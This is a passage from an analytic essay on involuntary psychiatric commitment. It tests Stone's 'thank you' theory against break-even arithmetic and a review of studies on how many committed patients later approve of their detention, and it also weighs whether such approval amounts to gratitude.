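Dworkin's own proposal for adults was a general one of this kind, based on hypothetical consent. We all know that we are sometimes ignorant, irrational or weak-willed, so he thought it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies", meaning rules that let the state restrain us in limited circumstances. He thought rational people would accept such rules most readily for decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse. His example was suicide, for which he supported an enforced waiting period but no absolute ban.

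The forecast has to be good enough that the total gains to patients who later approve at least equal the total wrongs done to those who don't. Suppose that a share p of the patients committed under a policy will later approve. Each of them gains b, and the policy wrongs each of the others by c. The average result per patient is pb − (1 − p)c, so the policy breaks even when c/b = p/(1 − p).

| Share who later approve (p) | Break-even ratio (c/b) |
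|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

If 60 of every 100 patients later approve, the policy does more good than harm as long as the wrong to each patient who objects is less than one and a half times the benefit to each who approves. If only 40 approve, the wrong must be less than two thirds of the benefit.

Nobody can measure c/b, but most people would probably put it well above 1. Dworkin proposed a rule for laws that restrict people for their own good: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty." Taken literally, this makes c twice as large as b, so two thirds of patients would have to approve for the policy to break even. By the same arithmetic, the clear and convincing standard for commitment, at about 75 per cent certainty, gives a ratio of 3, although courts apply that standard to the criteria in the statute,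 not to a forecast of gratitude. Under either standard, approval by a bare majority of patients would not be enough.

Patients who give no answer make p uncertain. If 50 in 100 approve, 30 object and 20 die or disappear, p could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the break-even ratio anywhere from 1 to about 2.3.

### What the sum leaves out

The policy benefits sixty patients but wrongs forty others, who lose their liberty for the sake of that benefit and get no compensation. A defender can reply, using Dworkin's insurance argument, that nobody knows before falling ill which group they will be in, so the policy offers everyone the same gamble. Similarly, people whose houses never burn down don't complain that their fire insurance premiums rebuilt someone else's.

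That is a good answer for people who can't tell which group they would be in. But a man who has taken antipsychotics twice and hated them both times has good reason to expect to be among the forty. The policy is a bad bet for him, and he would have rejected it if asked.

Any general rule applies to some people whom it doesn't help. Husak points out that seat belts make drowning more likely when a car plunges into water, and that air bags are more dangerous for unusually short drivers. Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, defends general laws partly because they don't distinguish finely between individuals, which lowers the risk of stigma. This defence does little to justify commitment, because the judge holds a hearing about Ruth alone and rules that she must go to hospital, whereas seat belt laws apply to every driver. Since the court examines each patient anyway, it also has less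 excuse for treating any of them as the average patient.

The sum also assumes that the policy does no wrong to patients who approve, which Sun would dispute. Sun describes a woman who tells her family, while well, that if she were ever on the brink of suicide she would want help, even against her will. When she breaks down they commit her, and she begs them not to. Sun thinks they do the right thing overall, but that their guilt is fitting because they have overridden the woman's attempt to protect her own body. If commitment wrongs all 100 patients by c, and 60 of them also gain b, the policy breaks even when the ratio of c to b is 0.6 instead of 1.5. That is probably too harsh on the policy, since the wrong to someone who asked for help in advance seems smaller than the wrong to someone who never wanted it, but it is hard to believe that the smaller wrong is always zero.

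Another problem is that b should include only what the force added. Dworkin held that the state must use any alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even at great expense. Suppose 20 of the 60 approving patients would have come in voluntarily after two days of conversation. They approve of a result they could have had without a judge. If we count them as neither gaining nor suffering from the force, 40 patients gained and 40 were wronged, so the break-even ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.

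Most of these difficulties would shrink if clinicians could predict who would later approve. Suppose c is twice b. Committing all 100 patients then produces 60 units of gain and 80 of wrong, so the policy fails. If clinicians can correctly identify 80 per cent of each group and commit only the patients they expect to approve, they commit 48 who will approve and 8 who will object, and send home 12 who would have approved. This produces 48 units of gain and 16 of wrong.

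Clinicians probably can't sort patients anything like that well. In March both groups are refusing, often in much the same words. Clinicians do have some clues, such as what a patient said after an earlier commitment, or whether the refusal depends on a false belief or on a lifelong dislike of medication. But they have little chance to learn from their mistakes, because only the patients they committed can tell them whether they are grateful for it. A patient they sent home, however she is doing, can't say with any confidence whether she would have been grateful to be committed. Patients who are still angry may also be the least willing to come back and talk, in which case a doctor who relies on memory will overestimate p.

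## How many patients later say their commitment was right?

Whether later approval can justify a policy of commitment depends partly on how many patients approve, and researchers have been asking them since around 1980. Depending on the study, from a third to more than four fifths do. Some of this variation is real, because hospitals and patients differ, but the figures also depend heavily on which patients the researchers managed to find, what they asked and when.

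### The first studies

Kane and colleagues (1983) interviewed 75 involuntary patients after admission. Before discharge, they re-interviewed 35 who had strongly objected to some aspect of their commitment. Both times they asked, "Should you have been committed?" The answers were significantly more favourable the second time, and patients whose symptoms had cleared up were the most likely to approve.

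Kane's team warned that their way of choosing patients could have produced some of this change, which otherwise looks like good support for Stone. Gardner and colleagues (1999) report the warning in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*. Statisticians call the problem regression to the mean. An extreme answer is usually due partly to chance, such as a terrible night on the ward, so the person's next answer tends to be closer to their average.

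Suppose 75 patients all have the same settled view of their commitment, a 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each answers 1 on a bad day and 5 on a good day, and good and bad days are equally common. A researcher who selects the strongest objectors will get the 37 or so who are having a bad day. By discharge, about half of these will be having a good day, so the group's average will rise from 1 to 3 even though nobody has changed their mind. If the researcher had asked all 75 again, the average would have stayed at 3.

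Kane's team sensibly chose objectors, since the thank-you theory is about people who refuse. The team could have reduced the problem by asking everyone twice in the first few days and selecting only those who objected both times. As it is, nobody can tell how much of the improvement was a real change of opinion.

For *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory* (1988), Beck and Golowka interviewed 104 patients in a state hospital and saw 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60, just under 40 people, were involuntary patients who had at first doubted that the hospital would help them. About four in ten of these (15 people) had come to see it as helpful by discharge. These 15 tended to be younger than the others, to have schizophrenia or a mood disorder, and to have improved during their stay. Beck and Golowka concluded that doctors should consider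 involuntary hospitalisation only where good treatment exists for a major mental illness, which is close to one of Stone's own conditions.

Even four in ten may be too high. Patients who had done well happened to be more likely to get a second interview, and they are also the most likely to be pleased.

Kane's team held its second interviews around the time of discharge, as did Beck and Golowka. Edelsohn and Hiday (1990) objected in *Civil Commitment* that patients still in hospital may not feel free to give their true opinion. They telephoned people in North Carolina six months after their commitment hearings, and everyone they reached had been living at home for at least a month. Of these 187 people, 58 per cent thought their commitment had been necessary. All 187 had spent at least five days on a ward before the hearing, but the courts had then released some and ordered others into outpatient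 treatment, so not all were committed inpatients.

The 187 people interviewed also came from a sample of 1,226. They were better educated than those Edelsohn and Hiday did not interview, and they had to have a working telephone. The survey left out anyone in hospital, jail or a nursing home at six months. This excluded 98 people in hospital, who might well have had a worse view of commitment.

Katsakou and Priebe (2006) reviewed 18 studies in *Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission* and reported that between 33 and 81 per cent of patients later regarded the admission as justified, the treatment as beneficial, or both. This range combines two questions, although people often cite it as a measure of approval of commitment. A patient can believe that the drugs worked and that nobody had any right to force him into hospital. Katsakou and Priebe also found that most involuntary patients improve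 substantially, and that those who improve more tend to look back more favourably. But in the studies near the bottom of the range, many patients probably improved and still disapproved of their commitment.

### England, Europe and Ireland

The largest English study is by Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2009), *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation*. From July 2003 to July 2005 they tried to recruit consecutive involuntary patients between 18 and 65 at 22 hospitals. They identified 1,570, interviewed 778 within a week of admission, and reached 396 of those a year later. They asked whether the admission had been justified, on a scale from 0 for "entirely wrong" to 10 for "entirely right". They counted any score above 5 as approval, and 40 per cent of patients approved. Among patients who had come in voluntarily but were detained within the first week, 42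 per cent did.

Over much the same period, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues recruited 2,326 patients in 11 European countries for *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010). They asked them, on the same scale, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" One month after admission, 1,732 patients answered, and 55 per cent of them scored above 5. At three months, 1,497 answered, and 63 per cent scored above 5.

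At three months, the share of patients who approved of their commitment was 46 per cent in Sweden, 54 per cent in England, 70 per cent in Germany and 86 per cent in Italy. The Swedish figure comes from only 54 people, so sampling error alone could move it by about 13 points either way. Differences in sex, diagnosis, living situation and symptom severity did not explain the larger gaps between countries.

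Dworkin's rule that one unjust loss of liberty is worse than two ruined lives would require about two thirds of patients to approve. Among patients who answered at three months, approval reached that level at the Czech, German, Italian and Slovak sites, but reached 75 per cent only at the Italian site. So whether a policy of commitment passes the test may depend on where the hospital is.

Priebe and his colleagues looked for an explanation in the countries' laws. They counted how many of seven legal protections, such as a court decision and guaranteed legal support, each country provided. Germany had all seven, Slovakia five and England one, which roughly matches how favourable the patients were. However, Sweden also had five, and Italy had only three. They acknowledged that this comparison was speculative and left many of the differences unexplained. They had also studied only one to five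 hospitals in each country, so some of the national differences may be differences between hospitals. Stone's test allows for this because it concerns treatment "in that particular institution", and patients' approval in Naples is not much of a reason to commit someone in East London.

For *Involuntary admission from the patients' perspective* (2010), O'Donoghue, Lyne and colleagues interviewed 81 involuntary patients at a Dublin hospital before discharge, and 72 per cent thought the admission had been necessary. The team interviewed 68 of the 81 again a year after discharge, and the share had fallen to 60 per cent. A third of the patients had changed their view, and most of these had turned against the admission.

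This is a problem for anyone who expects approval to keep growing as patients recover, but it is weaker evidence of a decline than it seems. If approval among the 68 patients started at about 72 per cent, as in the whole group, then roughly 15 of them turned against their admission and 7 came to approve of it. Even if patients were equally likely to change in either direction, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 13 per cent of the time. The Irish figures are clearer evidence that a single interview can mislead, because one patient in three gave a different answer the next time.

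Newer studies give similar figures, but they are small or less suited to the question. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu (2023) interviewed 131 involuntary patients at discharge from two South African hospitals, and 62 per cent said that their stay had been necessary. Nearly everyone invited took part, but the patients' own doctors had told them about the study and referred those who were willing. Shiina, Ojio and colleagues (2018), in *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services*, used an online marketing panel in Japan. Among respondents whose latest admission was ordered by a prefectural governor, one of the country's forms of involuntary admission, 19 (68 per cent) thought it had been necessary, but it is unknown how many eligible panel members ignored the survey. Linstow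 and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, too few for a useful percentage.

| Study | When patients answered | What they judged | Number who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues | Before discharge | Whether they should have been committed | 35 strong objectors, chosen from 75 patients | More favourable than at admission |
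| Beck and Golowka | At discharge | Whether hospital had helped | 60 of 104 | 15 of just under 40 involuntary doubters changed their minds |
| Edelsohn and Hiday, North Carolina | Six months after the hearing | Whether commitment was necessary | 187 of 1,226 sampled | 58% yes |
| Priebe and colleagues, England | One year after admission | Whether admission was justified | 396 of 1,570 eligible | 40% yes |
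| Priebe and colleagues, 11 countries | One month after admission | Whether admission was right | 1,732 of 4,651 eligible | 55% yes |
| Priebe and colleagues, 11 countries | Three months after admission | Whether admission was right | 1,497 of 4,651 eligible | 63% yes |
| O'Donoghue and colleagues, Ireland | Before discharge | Whether admission was necessary | 81 | 72% yes |
| The same Irish team | One year after discharge | Whether admission was necessary | 68 of the 81 | 60% yes |
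| Shozi and colleagues, South Africa | At discharge | Whether the stay was necessary | 131 of 137 invited | 62% yes |

### The patients who did not answer

The English figure of 40 per cent is based on 396 people, of whom about 158 approved of their commitment and 238 did not. The other 1,174 eligible patients gave no answer at one year. The approval rate among all 1,570 could therefore be anywhere from 10 per cent, if all the missing patients disapproved, to 85 per cent, if they all approved. For the 778 patients who gave a first interview, the same calculation gives a range of 20 to 69 per cent.

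Neither extreme is plausible, and the reasons patients are missing from the results help to narrow the range. The researchers never approached 313 patients because the hospitals did not tell them about the admission in time. There is no obvious reason to think these patients had unusual opinions. Staff kept the researchers away from another 117, mostly because they considered the patients too ill or too dangerous. At the first stage, 258 patients refused to take part or to see anyone, and a year later 122 more refused the interview or withdrew their consent. Some people refuse because they are busy or tired of questions, but anger at the hospital is also an obvious reason.

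If all 380 of these patients disapproved, and everyone else approved at the same rate as those who answered, about 30 per cent of all 1,570 would have approved. A majority would have approved only if 53 per cent of the missing patients did, and two thirds only if 76 per cent did, which is almost twice the rate among those who answered.

There is some evidence that losing patients between the first week and the one-year interview did little to distort the result. In the first week patients rated their satisfaction with treatment out of 10, and higher ratings predicted later approval. The average was 5.4 among those who came back and, calculated from the published averages, about 5.6 among those who did not, so the patients who dropped out had been no less satisfied at the start. The true share who approved among the 778 is therefore probably not very far from 40 per cent. The 792 patients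 who never gave a first interview cannot be checked in this way. Priebe and colleagues thought that the share might have been even smaller if they had reached everyone.

The European study also lost many patients. Of 4,651 who were eligible, 728 left before anyone could invite them, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. The same method gives a three-month range of 20 to 88 per cent for all eligible patients, and 41 to 76 per cent for those who joined. The Irish study is much smaller but lost far fewer people between interviews. Even if all 13 missing patients had given the same answer, between 51 and 67 per cent of the original 81 would have approved after a year. The range for the North Carolina survey, about 9 to 95 per cent, is so wide that the result is almost no guide to the views of people who went through a commitment hearing but did not answer the telephone.

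Hospital records include patients whom researchers couldn't interview. Within a year, English hospitals had readmitted 15 per cent of the 1,570 patients involuntarily and another 11 per cent voluntarily. Patients who return by choice show some trust in the hospital, so it is encouraging that 92 per cent of readmissions in Kane's sample were voluntary. In England, however, more than half of the patients who returned did so under compulsion, and in Ireland about half did. Involuntary readmission doesn't prove that a patient disapproved of the first commitment, since she may have approved while well and refused again once ill. But these records give little support to the idea that most patients learn from one commitment to come in willingly the next time.

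### How the question changes the answer

Edelsohn and Hiday asked the same 187 people several questions, and the answers varied with the wording. Looking back, 54 per cent thought that they should have been in hospital, 58 per cent that commitment had been necessary for them, and 47 per cent that its overall effect had been helpful. Only 25 per cent now thought that they had been dangerous, although the hearings were for people alleged to be both mentally ill and dangerous. Supporters and opponents of commitment could therefore each quote an accurate figure that favours their side.

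The share of patients who said their commitment was necessary depends on whether we count the 25 of the 187 who gave no usable answer. It is 58 per cent if we include them and 67 per cent if we leave them out.

Patients tend to be more positive about treatment than about being made to have it. In Dublin, 78 per cent found the treatment beneficial and 72 per cent found the admission necessary. Even fewer patients report positive feelings about being admitted. In South Africa, 62 per cent called the stay necessary and 58 per cent were relieved about the admission, but only 37 per cent were pleased about it.

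The European question has a different weakness: it asks whether it was right "that you were admitted" and does not mention force. Ruth might think she belonged in hospital but her sister and the doctors should have spent another day persuading her. She could reasonably answer 9 because the hospital saved her life, or 3 because of how she got there. Someone reading her score could not tell whether she had judged the hospital stay or the way she was admitted.

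Some links between insight and approval arise partly because the questionnaires count approval as insight. The insight scale that Shozi and colleagues used includes a question about whether the hospital stay was necessary, and a yes raises the patient's score. O'Donoghue's team used the same scale a year after discharge and found that patients with more insight were more likely to call their admission necessary. Part of that link is automatic, so it doesn't show that the patients who disapproved simply failed to understand their illness.

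Researchers also have to decide which scores count as approval. On the scale from 0 to 10, 5 is neutral, and both of Priebe's studies grouped patients who answered 5 with those who did not approve. *Determinants of Quality of Life and Treatment Satisfaction* (2022) used the same scale with long-term patients who had both a mental illness and an addiction, and labelled every score from 0 to 5 "unjustified".

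In the European study, 11 per cent of patients answered exactly 5 at three months. About 27 per cent scored below 5, so fewer patients leaned towards calling the admission wrong than the 37 per cent listed under "wrong" in the published results. Counting the fives as approval would raise the approval rate from 63 to 74 per cent, while requiring a score of at least 8, on the view that force needs more than lukewarm support, would lower it to 49 per cent. Some of the 238 English patients who did not approve were also neutral, so it is wrong to say that 60 per cent thought their commitment unjustified.

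The cutoff at 5 also exaggerates some differences between countries. Italy's 86 per cent looks far better than Slovakia's 69, but the average scores were almost equal, at 7.3 and 7.1. Italian patients mostly gave moderately favourable answers, which all count as approval. Slovak patients were more divided, and very high scores offset many of their low ones. In Spain, the share who approved rose between one month and three, while the average score fell slightly. A judge who wants to know how many patients strongly resent their commitment needs the full spread of scores.

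### Asking people who cannot leave

At the one-month interview, half of the European patients were still in hospital. Some may have feared that a critical answer would keep them there longer, which is reasonable when doctors treat disagreement as a lack of insight. Others may have been too angry about being detained to see any good in it. Fear would raise the share of patients who said their commitment was right, and anger would lower it.

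The European figures suggest that fear was not the main influence. By three months only 14 per cent of patients were still in hospital. If fear had produced much of the approval, approval should have fallen as patients went home, but it rose by eight points. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016) reanalysed 1,353 of the three-month interviews, from ten countries, and found 63 per cent approval when only 11 per cent of those interviewed were still on a ward. (Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force.) Fear could still have affected some patients, since recovery and relief at going home may have outweighed it in the averages.

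Some patients may also say their commitment was right out of politeness to the interviewer. Doctors carried out the first Irish interviews, so O'Donoghue's team tested this by randomly assigning a new group of voluntary and involuntary patients to either a clinician or a researcher who had personal experience of mental health difficulties. Patients were about equally likely to call their admission necessary with either interviewer, so politeness towards doctors probably does not explain the earlier result. However, 24 per cent of patients declined to be interviewed when the researcher asked for consent, compared with 8 per cent when a clinician asked.

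The effect of time is harder to separate from the effect of losing patients to follow-up. In 20 English hospitals outside the European study's East London site, 45 per cent of 371 patients approved of their commitment after one month and 50 per cent of 307 after three. The English one-year study found 40 per cent approval among 396 patients, but that figure covers all 22 hospitals in the study, including East London. Even within the 20 hospitals, at least 64 of the patients who answered at one month did not answer at three. Because the three figures come from different sets of patients, they do not establish that patients warm to their commitment as they recover and later sour on it.

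A fall like that can happen without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 300 patients answer at three months and 150 of them approve. If researchers can find only 90 of the approving patients at one year, but 135 of the others, approval drops from 50 to 40 per cent even if everyone they find gives the same answer as before. The patients who approved might be harder to find because they have moved away or gone back to work, for example. To learn whether opinions change, researchers have to compare each person's two answers, as the Irish team did.

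### Who comes round?

The thank-you theory is about patients who refuse, but the English and European percentages include everyone the hospitals detained, even patients who agreed from the beginning. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* (2022), a study of hospitals across Norway, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients told researchers after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. It also cites interviews with 59 of the English patients, about a quarter of whom had thought on admission that they needed to be there.

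Those 59 may not have been typical, but they show how much this could matter. If 25 in every 100 English patients approved of their admission at the start and never changed their minds, then only 15 of the other 75, or one in five, approved at one year. If some of the early supporters later changed their minds, as patients in Dublin did, then more than 15 of the others must have come to approve. Gardner and colleagues separated the two groups and found that about half of the American patients who at first denied needing hospital later said they had needed it, though some of these had entered voluntarily. Ruth refused, so a forecast for her should be based on other patients who refused. The overall figures of 40 and 63 per cent probably overstate her chances of approving.

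Predicting which refusers will later approve is harder still. The two large studies led by Priebe found different patterns. In England, patients who lived alone had about twice the odds of calling their admission justified, and Priebe's team suggested that they valued the company. In the European study, patients who lived alone were less favourable, and the team suggested that people who live with others have someone to talk the illness over with. Both explanations are plausible, but they account for opposite findings, so neither deserves much trust. Patients with schizophrenia were more negative in the European study, but diagnosis made no clear difference in England. Severity of symptoms at the start did not predict later approval in either study once the researchers allowed for other factors.

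The English team found that patients who were functioning worse at admission were more likely to approve of their commitment a year later. This fits Stone's emphasis on severe illness and suggests that doctors should be most cautious about committing people who are still coping fairly well.

Patients' opinion of their treatment in the first week was a more useful predictor. Each extra point out of 10 raised the odds of later approval by 27 per cent. If a patient who rates the treatment 3 has a 30 per cent chance of approving after a year, an otherwise similar patient who rates it 8 has a chance of about 59 per cent. But the doctors deciding in March whether to commit Ruth can't use her rating, because they learn it only after they have forced her to have treatment. They can still consider it when deciding how to treat her and how long to keep her.

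## Does agreeing that treatment was needed amount to gratitude?

Agreeing that treatment was needed often doesn't amount to gratitude. When Ruth says in June that she needed to be in hospital, she is judging how ill she was in March. She can say so without accepting that anyone should have forced her. Even if she also thinks the doctors were right to use force, she may not feel grateful to anyone. Despite the thank-you theory's name, most of the percentages that researchers have collected show how many patients thought they had needed treatment or that their admission was right, not how many felt thankful.

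Being grateful that something happened also differs from being grateful to someone. A couple may be grateful that it did not rain on their wedding day, which only means that they are glad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* explains that gratitude to a person involves more, such as wanting that person to do well or being ready to help them in return. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* (Telech, 2026) describes it as a response to another person's good will, not simply to a benefit. Ruth can be glad that she recovered whatever her doctors' motives were, but to be grateful to them, she has to believe that they acted for her sake and not, for example, out of fear of a lawsuit.

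The use of force makes it less clear that Ruth owes them thanks. The philosopher A. John Simmons held that nobody owes gratitude for a benefit forced on them against their will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made an exception for people who would have wanted the benefit if not for some impairing condition, such as drunkenness or mental disorder. Ruth seems to fit the exception, but to decide whether she does, we have to ask whether she would have agreed to treatment with a clear mind. This is a question of hypothetical consent. If we can show that she would have agreed, we already have an argument for committing her, and her thanks add little to it.

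A patient can also be grateful without approving of the detention. Most philosophers think we can owe thanks to someone who tried to help and failed. A man might thank the night nurse who sat with him during a detention he still thinks was wrong. So a hospital could receive many thank-you cards from patients who would not say it was right to lock them up.

### Patients who changed their minds

The best evidence on whether agreement brings warmer feelings comes from *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*. Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 patients, 140 of them involuntary, within two days of their admission to two university hospitals, one in Pennsylvania and one in Virginia. They interviewed about 270 again roughly a month after discharge, when the patients were living in the community and no law required them to accept treatment. Most of the others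 were hard to find. At admission, they had been no more likely to feel coerced, or to deny needing hospitalization, than those interviewed again.

Of the patients who answered both times, 64 had at first denied that they needed to be in hospital. A month after discharge, 33 of them (52 per cent) said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had at first agreed (5 per cent) changed their minds. At first sight, this supports Stone's theory, because patients who deny needing hospital seem far more likely to change their minds than patients who agree.

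But the 52 per cent includes people who had not been committed. Of the patients who denied at admission that they needed to be in hospital, 41 per cent had gone in voluntarily, some perhaps to please a relative. Among the committed patients who had denied it, 61 per cent still did a month after discharge. So only about four in ten of the people whom the thank-you theory is meant to cover had changed their minds. If volunteers made up the same share of the 64 as of all the patients who denied the need, about seven in ten volunteers must have changed their minds.

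Of the 39 patients who thought at admission that they had a mental illness but did not need to be in hospital, 25 (64 per cent) later said that they had needed it, compared with 8 of the 23 who had denied being ill. (The published figure for the first group is 76 per cent, but this appears to be the group's share of the 33 patients who changed their minds.) Patients who had felt coerced were less likely to change their minds, at 44 per cent against 72 per cent of those who had not. Neither anger at the time nor the severity of symptoms made a clear difference, so a doctor has little reason to use a patient's anger to predict whether they will later agree that they needed hospital.

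The gap between patients who felt coerced and those who did not has at least two possible explanations. Coercive treatment may turn people against the hospital. Or the patients who were surest they did not need help may have resisted the most, which led their families and the staff to use more pressure. Gardner and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and they also pointed out that some of the patients who never changed their minds may have been right.

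### Was it only a better mood?

People who are well and back at home may answer any question about the past more kindly. To see whether this explained the change, Gardner's team looked at what else the patients had said in both interviews. To measure perceived coercion, the team had asked patients four questions about their influence, control, choice and freedom in the decision to go into hospital. Patients had also answered four questions about whether people had listened to them, taken them seriously, treated them well and followed a fair process. Finally, they had described the pressure others had put on them and how they felt about being admitted.

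If a better mood had changed patients' answers about whether they needed admission, it should also have improved their answers about fairness and feelings. None of those answers improved significantly, and the small differences were towards more coercion and less fairness. This also makes it unlikely that patients were flattering the hospital for fear of being sent back, since a frightened patient would hardly call the admission necessary but unfair.

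Some of these questions test the idea better than others. A patient who remembers a threat will probably still report it on a good day, so a stable answer about threats is weak evidence about mood. Answers about fairness and feelings depend much more on a person's outlook, and they stayed the same too. It seems likely that the patients really had changed their minds, but only about whether they needed hospital.

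Gardner and colleagues concluded that the name "thank you" theory may be somewhat misleading, because coerced patients showed little sign of gratitude even when they accepted that they had needed treatment. They compared the patients to people who come through an ordeal stronger or wiser but feel no gratitude towards whoever put them through it. This fits Wertheimer's point that later approval does not undo the coercion.

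Their evidence that gratitude was absent is weaker than their evidence against a change of mood. The 33 patients who changed their minds were only about one in eight of those interviewed twice. If each had rated the coercion a full point lower on its five-point scale, the average for everyone interviewed twice would have fallen by about 0.12, which is probably too little to notice. The questions were also about the admission, not any particular person, so a woman who was still angry about the police car but thankful to her psychiatrist would have counted only as angry.

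The team also suggested that some of the patients may never have been as sure as they sounded. Someone arguing with a relative and two police officers may insist they don't need help more firmly than they believe it, and admit their doubts only once the argument is over. If so, the second interview partly recorded doubts that were there from the start, and some of these patients might have agreed to go in if the people around them had pressed them less.

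### Approving of the hospital but not the force

A patient may approve of being in hospital and object to what the staff did there. McLaughlin and colleagues reanalysed the European interviews in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*. Three months after admission, 57.7 per cent of patients whom staff had medicated by force thought the admission had been right, against 64.6 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for sex, diagnosis, symptoms and country. They counted medication as forced if staff held the patient down to inject it, or if at least three members of staff applied strong psychological pressure.

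The gap of seven percentage points is modest, and more than half of the patients who were forcibly injected, one of the most intrusive things a hospital can do, still thought they belonged there. The injection may not have caused the gap, because staff are most likely to use force on the patients who object most, and the analysis did not adjust for how strongly each patient had objected at the start.

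The same analysis found no link between approval and either seclusion (locking a patient alone in a room) or physical restraint, and McLaughlin and colleagues called forced medication unique in its effect. That claim is too strong, at least for seclusion, because staff had secluded only 84 patients and the estimate is therefore very imprecise. Seclusion could have reduced approval as much as forced medication did, or not at all.

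*Relationship between perceived coercion and perceived justification of coercive measures* (Wullschleger, Vandamme and colleagues, 2023) tested whether patients mind force less once they see why staff used it. In and around Berlin, 97 patients with psychosis rated 11 possible reasons for what had happened to them. Staff had restrained or secluded nearly all of these patients. Six of the reasons were about the patient's own condition, such as restlessness or danger to other people, and five were about the hospital's failings, such as incompetence, punishment or a shortage of staff. A separate questionnaire measured how badly the experience had affected the patients.

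Patients who accepted the reasons about their own condition were no less distressed than patients who rejected them. Those who blamed the hospital were much more distressed, but this is partly because some items on the distress questionnaire also touch on whether the measure was justified. People who had a terrible time may also look for someone to blame. The first result matters more for the thank-you theory, because it means a patient can agree that he was dangerous that night and still find the memory of being strapped down as distressing as a patient who disagrees.

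In South Africa, Shozi and colleagues also found that many more patients called their stay necessary than felt pleased about the admission. Even if every pleased patient also thought the stay necessary, at least 33 of the 131 thought it necessary without being pleased. Relief was more common than pleasure, perhaps because a person can be relieved that a crisis is over without being glad of how it ended.

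Poor insight into their illness can explain only part of why so few patients were pleased. Among patients with good insight, 43 per cent were pleased, compared with 25 per cent of the others, but a third were still angry. Seventy per cent of the patients with good insight reported a high level of coercion, which was not significantly below the 79 per cent among those with poor insight. They were also more likely to say that nobody had listened to them (53 per cent against 35), although a difference of that size could be chance. Shozi and colleagues suspected that the angriest patients had never been referred to them. If so, the real share of pleased patients was even lower.

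### Why patients call it right or wrong

Scores and percentages don't show what patients object to. Katsakou, Priebe and Rose (2007), in *Differences between patients with positive and negative views*, held long interviews with 60 involuntary patients in England. When patients' views changed, it was usually because they gradually realised how unwell they had been and that they had needed treatment.

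Most of the English patients said they had been mentally unwell before admission, and most had felt out of control during treatment. This was true whether they thought the commitment right or wrong. They disagreed mainly about whether anything short of force would have worked.

Those who thought the commitment right tended to say that they could not recognise their illness while they had it. One said that as a voluntary patient they would have left before getting better. Another, who had stabbed a relative's partner, thought they would have killed somebody or themselves if nobody had stepped in. A schoolteacher was glad of the commitment because they would have lost their job after a few more days in the classroom. These patients approve of the force itself because they think they would have refused any alternative.

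Among those who thought it wrong, one believed that two visits a day from a community nurse would have been enough. Another accepted having been ill and in need of care, but said that outpatient treatment and medication would have sufficed and that the hospital had made things much worse. A third described police officers dragging them out of their home in handcuffs. Afterwards the neighbours called them mad and children threw stones at their windows. Recovery doesn't lessen that kind of harm, and a patient who now fully understands the illness may still resent the people who sent the police.

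Another group of patients had mixed views. One had agreed to go into hospital, but doctors detained them anyway without giving an explanation that made sense to them. This patient thought going to hospital was right but being sectioned was unfair. If researchers asked only whether the treatment was needed, this patient's answer would count in favour of commitment, even though they had been willing to accept the treatment without it.

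Some patients who object to the force are surely mistaken about what it took to help them. If a community nurse had visited them at home instead, they might have locked the nurse out on the second day. But the patients who say that nothing less than force would have worked are also guessing, because neither group can know what would have happened without it.

The nine Danish patients with schizophrenia whom Linstow and Urfer-Parnas interviewed were more negative. None thought the admission had been wholly necessary, and none saw it as an act of care. Some said they had improved, but they credited good contact with staff and other patients, not the hospitalisation. Their answers show that someone can benefit during a commitment without being grateful for it. Gratitude for the commitment makes no sense to a patient who doesn't believe the doctors were trying to care for him.

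Other patients accept the decision but object to the way staff carried it out. Bartl, Stuart and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users' and carers' experiences of assessment*, quote someone who gave evidence to a review of English mental health law in 2018. This person could see in hindsight why detention had been necessary, but not "why it was such a needlessly unpleasant experience". A hospital could address that complaint without committing fewer people.

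Acceptance can also be resignation, though from the outside it can look very much like agreement. A patient in *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* (2018) did not believe that he needed the drugs but took them to avoid months on the ward and a forced injection. "I swallow the tablet and bite me tongue," he said. Bartl and colleagues likewise found that patients sometimes accepted treatment to avoid conflict or the threat of more coercion.

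### What 291 interview studies can show

In *Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare*, Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues (2026) gathered 291 studies, published between 1991 and June 2025, in which patients described coercion in their own words. Of these studies, 279 contained at least one negative experience, 167 at least one positive experience and 166 at least one mixed experience.

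Nyttingnes and colleagues also compared studies of involuntary admission that took place during the stay with studies that looked back on it. If patients commonly come to accept what they first opposed, the later accounts should be more favourable. They wrote that a marked difference would have given the thank-you theory tentative, indirect support, but they found hardly any difference. Negative experiences were just as common in the later studies, and only about 2.5 per cent more of those studies contained a positive one. Mixed experiences did become more common, which may mean that patients see more sides of the matter over time.

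The figure of 279 out of 291 counts studies, and a single patient reporting a bad experience is enough for a study to count as negative, so it does not mean that 96 per cent of patients had a bad experience. Where the number of coerced patients was known, the studies averaged about 19 each. If only one patient in five had anything bad to report, the chance that none of the 19 did would be 0.8 to the power of 19, or about 1.4 per cent, so nearly 99 per cent of such studies would still count as negative. Nyttingnes and colleagues warn against using their counts to work out how many patients hold a view.

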